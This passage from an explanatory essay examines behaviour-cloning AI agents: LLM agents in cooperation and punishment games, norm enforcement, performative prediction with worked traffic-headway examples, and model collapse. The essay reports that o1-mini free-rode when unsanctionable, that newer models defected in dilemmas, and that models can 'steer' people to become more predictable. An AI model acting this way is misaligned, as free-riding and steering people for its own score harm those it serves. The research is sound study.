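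Agents normally saw what the recipient had done, what the recipient's last partner had done before that, and one step further back. When they saw only the first step, Claude improved less and Gemini's progress disappeared. This fits the theory, since an agent can't tell justified punishment from meanness without knowing whom somebody refused.

In a second version, donors could also punish recipients by paying to destroy twice as much of their wealth. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which impoverished everyone. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% and grew richer than before. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them richer, although the runs vary too much to be sure. Even if it was, a clone trained on this society would see only about six punishments in 10,000 encounters.

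It is also unclear whether the better strategies won because they were better. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so the model may lean towards generosity whenever it rewrites a strategy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the design cannot rule this out, and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to separate this tendency from the effect of selection.

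### How language models punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied punishment directly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which each receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. In each round, they could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. In the group with sanctions, a member could pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

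| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

Much like the clone in the illustration, the first three models contribute and almost never punish. However, the low punishment figures are weaker evidence than they look, because these groups had no free riders to punish. Testing whether Llama would punish a free rider would require putting one in the group.

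The two models at the bottom are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They punished more and contributed less. o1-mini's written reasoning was that contributing nothing maximised its payoff where nobody could sanction it.

Models that do punish may punish the wrong players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family. Adding a punishment stage raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Three of the six sizes tended to punish those who contributed most, while the largest leaned towards punishing those who contributed least. Renaming punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" shifted contributions by several tokens at some sizes, in no consistent direction.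 Teo warns that the choice of targets was unstable and that the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment.

Other work suggests that models will pay to punish when given the option. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a language model watches one player divide money with another and can pay to punish an unfair division that did not affect it. The study reports that across 60 such trials, the models gave more weight to emotion than to cost. This makes the reply that clones can be built to punish plausible, but Teo's results are a reason to check whom they punish.

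### Newer models and mixed groups

The models in most of these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, with and without reasoning, and found that all of them consistently defected in one-off dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. This undermines the illustration's assumption that the newcomers comply. If they instead weigh gains against penalties as people do, but never punish, everyone cheats once they make up more than half the population, and continues to do so through full replacement.

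Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that make cooperation rational. The two that worked best were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each does, and a mediator to whom players can hand over their decision. Cooperation based on repeated play declined drastically when partners changed from round to round, which is when people rely on norms. Selecting for the highest-earning agents increased cooperation under these mechanisms. Formal institutions may therefore sustain cooperation among selfish agents, as norms do among people, provided that someone sets them up.

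Evidence from agents outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents post. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action, and found that these drew a larger proportion of warnings and objections than other posts. They read this as agents beginning to enforce norms.

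The method is too crude to establish that. A post counted as prompting action if it contained a word such as "use", "do" or "should", and a comment counted as enforcement if it contained one such as "risky" or "unsafe". Nobody checked whether the advice was dangerous or whether any agent followed it. The agents also lose nothing by posting warnings, whereas upholding a norm against real temptation requires somebody to make a sacrifice. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that every 30 minutes the agents fetch instructions from the site that tell them to take part and encourage them to be friendly. Much of what looks like a society forming may therefore result from agents following the same instructions.

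Mixed groups of people and agents matter most for intermediate shares, but researchers have hardly studied them. Ashery and colleagues leave them to future work. The experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier used pairs, which have no bystanders, so they could not test whether people start to cheat when bystanders stop punishing.

### Rules that serve no direct purpose

Many norms protect nobody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone else, and important if breaking it does. Their example is the Awá of Brazil, whose men treat the feathers of their arrows with smoke and keep the arrows warm, though neither practice seems to improve the arrows. The one man who makes his arrows differently is mocked and left out of village life.

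They argue that silly rules help people learn whether others will still enforce the important ones, because every encounter that involves a silly rule gives them another chance to find out. In their simulations, each group has 100 members, 60% of them punishers. A victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers.

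The researchers then made the members unsure whether the share of punishers was really 60%. When nine encounters in ten involved silly rules and enforcing these was only a small burden, about three-quarters of the groups survived. Groups with few silly rules mostly lost their members before they could learn that the doubt was unfounded. If the true share of punishers dropped to 40%, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, as they should when a group no longer protects anyone. If signalling was a large burden, silly rules made otherwise sound groups collapse.

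Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. They leave the question open, but the effect of agents that don't punish at all can be estimated roughly from their numbers. Replacing a share p of the group with such agents lowers the share of punishers from 60% to 0.6(1 − p). That share falls below one half once p passes 1/6 (about 17%), and reaches 40% when p is one third. People would then be right to leave. Agents that enforced only the important rules would do less harm, but people would have fewer chances to see that enforcement still worked.

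*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied how agents learn to punish. The agents collected berries in a small simulated world and learned by trial and error. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps. In runs without a taboo, no population learned to avoid it. In runs with one, eating the berry marked the eater in a colour that every other agent could see. If an agent hit a marked agent with a "punishing beam", the marked agent lost 35 points and the punisher gained a net 15. An agent that hit an unmarked one lost 20 points.

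The agents first stopped punishing innocent agents, then became good at punishing marked ones, and then learned to leave the berry alone. Adding a taboo on a second, harmless berry gave them more practice. Populations with two taboos ate less poison than those with one, and later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also earned more reward in the middle of training, but not at the end. A later paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also finds that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

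Learners in this world learned to punish violations before they learned to comply. For imitation, that order matters more than the taboo itself. A clone trained on the finished population would see plenty of compliance but few punishments to copy. Recordings from the middle of training would be better training data because they would contain more punishments.

However, the experiment has a large gap because it doesn't address second-order free riding, in which agents leave punishment to others. Its agents earned 15 points for each correct punishment, so they had no reason to do this. The experiment shows how agents can learn to punish when they are rewarded for it.

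### Norms that depend on the situation

In both of these models, the list of forbidden acts is fixed, and the only problem is whether anyone enforces it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo and colleagues, argues that there is no fixed list. Instead, what is appropriate depends on the situation, and people sustain it through sanctions. The two positions are closely related, since Leibo was also an author of the berry experiment, and the paper credits Gillian Hadfield, an author of both works on silly rules, with a vital part in most of its ideas.

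The two accounts nevertheless point to different faults in a clone. If the silly-rules models are right, evaluators should stage a known violation and check whether the clone punishes it. If appropriateness depends on context, a clone can pass that test and still misjudge what counts as a violation in places its recordings do not cover. For example, a clone whose recordings come from a city where drivers honk as a greeting may not recognise honking as an insult in another city.

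*Reading the Room* (2026) describes a way to test the second ability. The test uses 48 invented, arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, that are unlikely to appear in language models' training data. A community enforces the norms without stating them, and a newcomer has to infer them from how others react. Because the norms are new, a model that conforms must have learned them from the community, which also addresses the objection about data leakage.

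If sanctions sustain a standard, people also learn of changes to it through those sanctions. Clones that no longer learn after deployment would not pick up these changes, and if they did not sanction anyone, they would not help others learn of them either.

### Whether copies would strengthen norms or weaken them

The case for clones is that they could be more dependable than people. A clone doesn't jump queues when it is late, for example. If clones reported every violation they saw, the expected penalty in the illustration would rise from 2 points to 2 + 3p, so cheating would become less attractive with every person they replaced. Clones could also rescue a failing norm. If a quarter of a human group can overturn a convention, clones that consistently follow a good one might lead people to adopt it long before clones were the majority.

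AI clones that tirelessly punish norm violations need good judgement, because their mistakes are no longer independent. Today, a person who does something harmless but unusual may annoy one bystander in ten. If every clone misreads the act in the same way, every clone that person passes will punish them, just as firms that share a hiring algorithm all reject the same applicant.

The case against clones rests on the weaker assumption that engineers will keep copying recorded behaviour and scoring the copy on how closely it matches. Compliance is common in such recordings and punishment is rare, so clones should be expected to comply but rarely punish unless someone intervenes. The language models that cooperated best in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game almost never punished, though they had little occasion to. No experiment has yet raised the share of such agents in a human group to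 see when people begin to cheat.

Firmness can also be a drawback, because norms sometimes need to change. People change them by breaking them and finding that others no longer mind. Clones that kept punishing violations of last year's norm would hold it in place until someone retrained them.

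## Performative prediction: models that change the behaviour they predict

Once clones are common, engineers who retrain them to keep them in step with people must use recordings of people who have already adapted to the previous version. The engineers are then training on behaviour that their own product helped to cause. Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts.

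Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem of predictions that change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that people's reactions would always make a published economic forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of drivers will take the coast road. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so if the result changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast must match the result it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies the same question for forecasts about individuals, such as a forecast of a patient's risk of heart disease that affects how doctors treat the patient.

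### Risk, stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original paper *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's settings. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that people produce once model θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

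PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Engineers can check stability by collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even when a better one exists.

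### An illustration: cloned cars and a shrinking gap

Suppose that drivers keep a headway of 2.0 seconds on average, meaning the time gap to the car in front, and that engineers train a clone to do the same. People come to trust the clones and follow more closely. When the clones keep θ seconds, people respond with an average of

0.6 + 0.5θ seconds.

When the clones keep a headway of 2.0 seconds, people move to 1.6. The engineers retrain the clones on new recordings, so the clones move to 1.6 too, and people then move to 1.4. Further retraining brings the clones to 1.4, 1.3 and then 1.25. The process settles at 1.2 seconds, where people keep the same headway as the clones.

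A monitoring team would see only improvement, as the clones' error in predicting people's average headway falls from 0.4 seconds to 0.2, then 0.1, and eventually to zero. Meanwhile, cars follow each other more closely. After the fifth retraining, the clones keep a headway of 1.225 seconds, just below the gap of about 1.24 seconds that the earlier car-following example needed for stability.

Nor would it help to look for the performatively optimal model instead. If the loss is the squared error and the spread of people's headways stays the same, then

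PR(θ) = spread + (0.6 − 0.5θ)²,

which is also lowest at 1.2 seconds. Stability and optimality coincide here, and both describe how well the model predicts. Neither takes any account of crashes or jams unless somebody puts them into the loss.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. When θ changes by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
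- γ measures how sharply the loss curves. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, a property called strong convexity.
- β measures how much the data matter to the fit. The slope changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit, a property called smoothness.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error (y − θ)², γ and β are both 2, so the population's sensitivity ε must be below 1. In the headway example it is 0.5, and the distance to 1.2 seconds halves every round.

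The proof starts with the engineers changing the model by an amount Δ. The data then move by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the loss at the old best fit by at most βεΔ. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of change in the model, so the best fit moves by at most βεΔ/γ to bring the slope back to zero. When βεΔ/γ is less than Δ, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before.

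Now suppose people respond more strongly, with an average headway of −0.24 + 1.2θ. A headway of 1.2 seconds is still stable, but the clones will not reach it unless they start there. From 1.1 seconds, retraining gives 1.08, 1.06 and 1.03, and by the fourteenth round the formula gives a negative headway. From 2.0 seconds, it gives 2.16, 2.35 and 2.58, and the headway keeps growing. Real drivers would stop responding this way long before either extreme, so a slope above 1 means that the headway moves further from the stable value each round until something outside the formula stops it.

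Retraining can also fail because people respond in jumps. Adapting an example by Perdomo and colleagues, suppose people keep a headway of 1.0 second whenever the clones keep at least 1.5 seconds, and 2.0 seconds otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, and no single headway is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid this with a randomised form of stability, in which the developer deploys a random mixture of models. If half the clones' deployments were just above 1.5 seconds and half just below, people's headways would average 1.5 seconds over all the recordings, and retraining on them would not shift the clones' average headway. It is unclear whether anyone would want a fleet whose headway varies at random.

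The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, and the losses of neural networks are generally not strongly convex in their parameters, so it doesn't directly cover a modern driving network. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that isn't strongly convex, for which retraining jumps between two extremes however weakly people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work in which Mofakhami and colleagues need weaker conditions, because they measure people's response to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, drivers react to what a navigation system tells them and know nothing of its parameters.

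### People who take time to adapt

In the original framework, D(θ) describes how people behave once they have adjusted to the model, however long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's model treats them. Following distance is a habit, so it could well change slowly.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. In one version, a fixed fraction of the population adjusts to the current model in each round. If a fifth of drivers adjust between retrainings, the headway example still ends at 1.2 seconds, but the remaining difference from that value shrinks by only 10% per round. After three retrainings the clones keep 1.78 seconds instead of 1.3, and they fall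 below 1.24 seconds on the thirtieth retraining instead of the fifth. Each update looks harmless, and a trial lasting a few updates would miss most of the change.

Habit can also destabilise a loop that would otherwise settle. Suppose people's new headway is a constant plus 0.6 times their own last headway plus 0.6 times the clones' headway. Without habit, the loop would settle because the response to the clones is well below 1. But a retrained clone copies people's last headway, so the two effects add together and every change grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Brown and colleagues prove that convergence in this setting requires ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1. For squared error, this halves the limit on the sensitivity ε from 1 to 0.5.

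They also simulated three groups of loan applicants. The first reacted to the lender's newest model, the second to the model before it, and the third to the model before that. The lender's model became accurate long before it stopped changing, except when applicants responded very strongly. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a population has finished adapting.

### Several fleets at once

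Suppose two companies each retrain on the same drivers, whose average headway is −0.24 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ when the two fleets keep headways of θ₁ and θ₂. Both companies learn from the same recordings, so they arrive at the same headway, θ. The drivers' average headway is then −0.24 + 1.2θ, which is the runaway case again. Either company could miss this by holding the other's headway fixed, measuring a sensitivity of 0.6 and concluding that retraining will settle.

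Results are better for some games with several learners. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study agents whose incentives all follow from one shared function and whose policies change the environment's rules and rewards. If the environment is not too sensitive to those policies, a stable equilibrium exists, and standard learning methods come close to it.

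*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows how badly learning can go otherwise. The learners all predict one outcome, which moves against their predictions, much as a road fills up once everyone expects it to be empty. Each learner influences the outcome, and L is the sum of these influences. In every round, each learner adjusts its model in the direction that reduces its own error, by an amount that depends on its learning rate, η.

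When the learners start with the same model and there are only two features to weigh, they stay identical. The weight x that they put on one feature then follows the rule

next x = x / [ x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − v)) ],

where v is the stable weight and a grows in proportion to η(1 + L). In the paper's simulation, v is 0.7 and a is 20η(1 + L). A small distance from v is multiplied in each round by

1 − a v(1 − v) = 1 − 0.21a,

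so the learners settle only if a is below about 9.5. With η = 0.05, this means a total influence below about 8.5. At L = 14 the simulation is chaotic. From a starting weight of 0.20, the rule gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never calms down.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed learning rate, the system is chaotic when total influence exceeds a level they call a carrying capacity. By chaotic, they mean that some starting points have paths that keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. A lower learning rate raises the limit but does not remove it. In the simulated example, cutting the learning rate η to 0.01 raises the influence at which the learners stop settling from about 8.5 to about 47.

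In this model the stable point is also the optimal one, so the learners' objectives don't conflict. They overshoot because they all correct at once, and each makes a correction that would be about right if it were the only learner. Copies of one system are the worst case because they make the same correction at the same time.

This carries over only partly to roads, because total influence in the model grows with every new learner, whereas ten companies sharing the same traffic may have no more influence on people than one company with all the cars. In that case, whether a city could exceed its carrying capacity depends on how strongly people respond to automated cars as a whole, and the number of companies may matter little.

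### Learning, steering and power

A model can achieve a low performative risk by fitting people as they are or by changing them into people who are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that people produce while model φ is in use. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ].

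Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the bracket.

In the headway example, suppose the current clones keep a headway of 2.0 seconds and people keep 1.6. On today's data, a new clone that keeps 1.6 seconds has no average error, while one that keeps 1.2 has a squared error of 0.16. After deployment, the 1.2-second clone is the more accurate one, because people respond to it by keeping exactly 1.2 seconds. They respond to the 1.6-second clone by keeping 1.4, which gives it a squared error of 0.04. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that improve themselves, where even a fixed outside test can select the wrong update if deploying it changes the environment it has to work in.

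When a model can steer outcomes, a wrong forecast can also score better than a correct one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, and it is correct. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Overstating the chance makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

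The same thing could happen on the road. Suppose people's headways vary less when the clones drive closer, with a standard deviation of 0.3θ. Retraining still ends at 1.2 seconds, but performative risk is now lowest when the clones keep a headway of 0.88 seconds and people keep about 1.04. A company that minimised this risk would push traffic closer together than plain retraining does, because people's headways are easier to predict when the clones drive closer. The gap between stable and optimal models can be larger when people respond more strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where L here is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data.

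Finding the optimum is usually harder than retraining. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which performative risk is convex, so an algorithm can find the minimum by reducing the risk step by step. One condition is that ε is less than γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining.

A firm can steer only as far as people respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define its performative power as

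the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the firm would cause.

If a company's cars keep a headway of 1.2 seconds and it could choose anything from 1.0 to 2.0, choosing 2.0 would have the most effect on people's headways, moving them from 1.2 seconds to 1.6. The company's power over headways is therefore 0.4 seconds, or 0.04 if only a tenth of drivers ever meet its cars. It could use that power for good by fixing its cars' headway at 2.0 seconds instead of copying people's.

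In the economic models that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopolist has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave a firm that tries to change their behaviour. Competition between robotaxi companies gives other drivers little protection of this kind, because only passengers can switch companies.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests judging a model both by how strongly it can change its surroundings and by how severe the changes would be. A small robotaxi fleet would rate low on strength but high on potential severity, and only its strength would increase with its share of traffic.

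### What researchers have measured

The most useful measurements come from web search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's search results at random. Consistently moving the top result down changed its clicks by as much as 66%. They then work out what this could mean for a shopping site that competes with Google. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and the average effect there is four-fifths of 66%. Google could then redirect

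0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of those visitors. The experiment supports the 66%, and the other figures are partly assumptions.

Nothing comparable exists for driving. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments in any field. Doing so would mean releasing many versions of a model and waiting each time for people to adapt, which could be expensive or even unethical. Most experiments therefore use invented responses or add an invented response to real data. The smaller gaps that people sometimes leave around automated cars suggest the direction of the response, but the headway example depends on the slope of people's response to changes in the automated cars' own headway, which nobody has measured.

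A prediction's effect on behaviour is hard to measure when every car in a fleet drives the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that to separate this effect from everything else that affects people, researchers need records of the predictions and some suitable variation in them, ideally random. If every car keeps the same headway for a year and people's headways shrink, the cause could be the cars, the weather or a new speed limit. A company could learn more by varying the headway slightly between cities or weeks. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops methods for estimating how strongly behaviour responds to predictions, with confidence regions for the estimates, and applies them to language models that keep learning from their own use.

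A pilot scheme can also mislead in a way that more data from the same people won't correct. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's effect on the people in its sample from its effect on everybody else. In their worst case, the predictions change people's behaviour in ways that make them come true in the sample but fail in the wider population. For instance, drivers in a pilot city might learn to treat the clones courteously while drivers elsewhere learn to cut in front of them.

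Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed response rule exists or how sensitive it is. They recommend reading the theorems as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly.

### When clones replace the people who respond

Most of this theory concerns a population that reacts to a model's predictions. A clone partly fits this description, because engineers train it to predict what a person would do. But it also acts on its predictions, and it replaces a person whose behaviour would otherwise have been in the data.

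Performative reinforcement learning studies systems that act, where the deployed policy changes both the rewards and how the environment moves from one situation to the next. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work aimed only for stable policies, which may be worse than optimal ones. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Farina and Perdomo's mixtures of models to this setting and reaches a local form of stability without requiring a limit on the environment's sensitivity.

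Replacement needs another step. If clones make up a share p of traffic, the behaviour on the road is the mixture

(1 − p) × H(θ, p) + p × C(θ, p),

where H is how people behave and C is how clones behave. For any fixed p, one can call the whole mixture D(θ) and apply the retraining theorem. But the theorem then gives no information about any other value of p, which is what a developer with a growing fleet needs to know.

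To go further, one has to assume how people's behaviour depends on the share. Suppose people keep 2.0 seconds behind another person and 0.6 + 0.5θ behind a clone, and meet each in proportion to its share. Their average headway is then

2.0(1 − p) + p(0.6 + 0.5θ).

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse mixtures of this form, in which a fraction α of the data does not respond to the model. Here α is 1 − p, the share of encounters with other people. They prove that retraining keeps up with the stable model if

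ε < γ / ((1 − α)β),

using the smallest α over the whole period. The part of the data that does not respond acts as an anchor, and each clone that replaces a person removes some of it.

If engineers retrain only on recordings of people, the headway settles at (2 − 1.4p)/(1 − 0.5p) seconds.

| Share of clones | Stable headway (seconds) | Distance left after each retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.98 | 2.5% |
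| 25% | 1.89 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.52 | 37.5% |
| 95% | 1.28 | 47.5% |
| Close to 100% | 1.20 | 50% |

When clones make up half the traffic, only a third of the eventual tightening has happened. In a trial with clones at 5% of traffic, the change would be two hundredths of a second, which nobody would notice.

The change can also be abrupt. If people's response to a clone has a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.5, retraining settles as long as 1.2p is below 1, which means the share p must be below about 83%. Above that, retraining diverges. A developer could retrain successfully for years while the fleet grew, then find that the same procedure no longer worked.

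These results depend on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that people respond smoothly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in standard models of perfectly rational people, who respond in jumps, mixing in some people who do not respond can make stable points disappear instead of anchoring the system. The results also assume that clones replace typical people. If cautious drivers are the first to give up driving, the average headway of the remaining human drivers falls even if no individual changes. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models a related process, in which fixed groups' shares of a population shift with how accurately the model serves each group. Finally, the results represent a clone by a single number, which cannot describe a real clone because its behaviour depends on who is around it.

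Lambrecht and Laurière's mean-field results cover the opposite case, in which clones replace everyone but the behaviour they copied stays fixed. In a real transition, clones would replace some people while the rest changed their behaviour.

Some training data already mixes human writing with the output of language models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) examined the peer reviews of a recent leading AI conference, where AI had generated 21% of the reviews. Those reviews gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews and put less weight on clarity and significance. If the papers were otherwise comparable, the AI reviews would have raised the conference's average score by about 0.2 points even if no human reviewer changed their standards. In a separate experiment on people's writing, extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more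 essays that took no side on the question they were supposed to answer. An AI reviewer trained on that conference's reviews would therefore imitate a mixture of people, people who had worked with a model, and the model itself.

The same would happen to a driving company that could not separate clones from people in its recordings. In the headway example, the stable headway would not change at any share below 100%, because clones that already match people do not shift the average. But clones that do not match people would pull the average towards themselves. At a share of 90%, each retraining would leave 94.5% of the difference between their headway and the stable one, compared with 45% if the company used only recordings of people. At 100%, with no people left to correct the clones, any headway would reproduce itself exactly, so the clones would be performatively stable at 2.0 seconds, at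 1.2, or at a headway too short for any car to stop in time.

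## Copies trained on the behaviour of other copies

Clones that copied one another exactly, as in the last calculation, would at least keep behaving the same way. Real clones learn from a limited number of recordings, and more can be lost as the share of recordings showing earlier clones grows. Rare behaviour can drop out of the data, and the population can lose the members who would have noticed that its common behaviour was no longer right.

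### How rare behaviour disappears

Suppose that drivers swerve onto the hard shoulder in 1 of every 10,000 situations, to avoid a crash. Engineers record 10,000 situations and train a clone that reproduces the frequencies in the recordings perfectly. If a behaviour has probability q and there are M recordings, the chance that none of them shows it is (1 − q)^M, which here is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

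A clone trained on recordings that contain no swerve never swerves, and neither does any clone that learns only from it, so the loss is permanent. If the swerve survives the first round, it is about as likely to be lost in the next. After ten rounds in which each clone learns only from the one before, the chance that the swerve has been lost is about 84%. With 100,000 recordings per round, the chance is still about 18%.

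Across many such chains of clones, swerving stays as common on average as it was at the start, because the few chains that keep it tend to end up with more of it. But a company's fleet follows only one chain, so it could still lose swerving.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the early stage of "model collapse". In the late stage, the model bears little resemblance to the original data. The paper proves that a chain like the one above must end with a single behaviour, and that each behaviour's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A model too simple to represent the data, or training that doesn't find the best fit, can add further error to that from sampling.

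They also ran the process on a small language model. The first generation learned from Wikipedia articles, and each later generation learned from text the previous one had produced. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was 34 for the model trained on real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw no real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles, the deterioration was minor.

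The way a model generates its output can speed up the loss. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain that settings which favour likely outputs prune the rare ones, and what remains becomes the next training set. In the extreme case, the clone at the one-lane bridge always takes the most common action, which removes every rarer action in one round, however many recordings the clone learned from.

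### Keeping the original recordings

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that nobody deletes the old data after training a model. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. For a simple linear model, the expected error after n rounds is

replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

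where c is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing gives an error of 10c and accumulating gives 1.55c. The reason is that the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data by then, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i².

In experiments, small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but did as well or better when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. For an image model trained on photographs of faces, error rose even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A limit on the average error therefore does not guarantee that rare features survive.

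Whether an error of 1.55c counts as a success depends on the comparison. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to c/10. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and by that standard accumulation also leads to collapse here.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one group called it collapse because the error had increased, and another disagreed because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely given how laboratories train large models. In the simplest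 model, the time until only one output remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For the world's text, that would allow trillions of generations. They do expect rare data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much and how fast.

Later theoretical work supports both sides. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases outside those assumptions where models collapse arbitrarily quickly. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, which is a much milder failure than degrading into nonsense.

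Accumulation helps because the recorded swerve stays in the archive, but it is not enough. If the clones never swerve, adding nine batches of their driving, each as large as the original archive, reduces the swerve's share from 1 in 10,000 recordings to 1 in 100,000. Engineers can correct this by giving such recordings extra weight, if they know which ones matter.

### Emergency manoeuvres and refusals

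Ordinary records contain few emergencies, so the behaviour that prevents the worst outcomes is among the first that copies lose. As with the missing braking in the merging example, losing it barely changes the imitation error, and the clone drives normally except when it needs to swerve.

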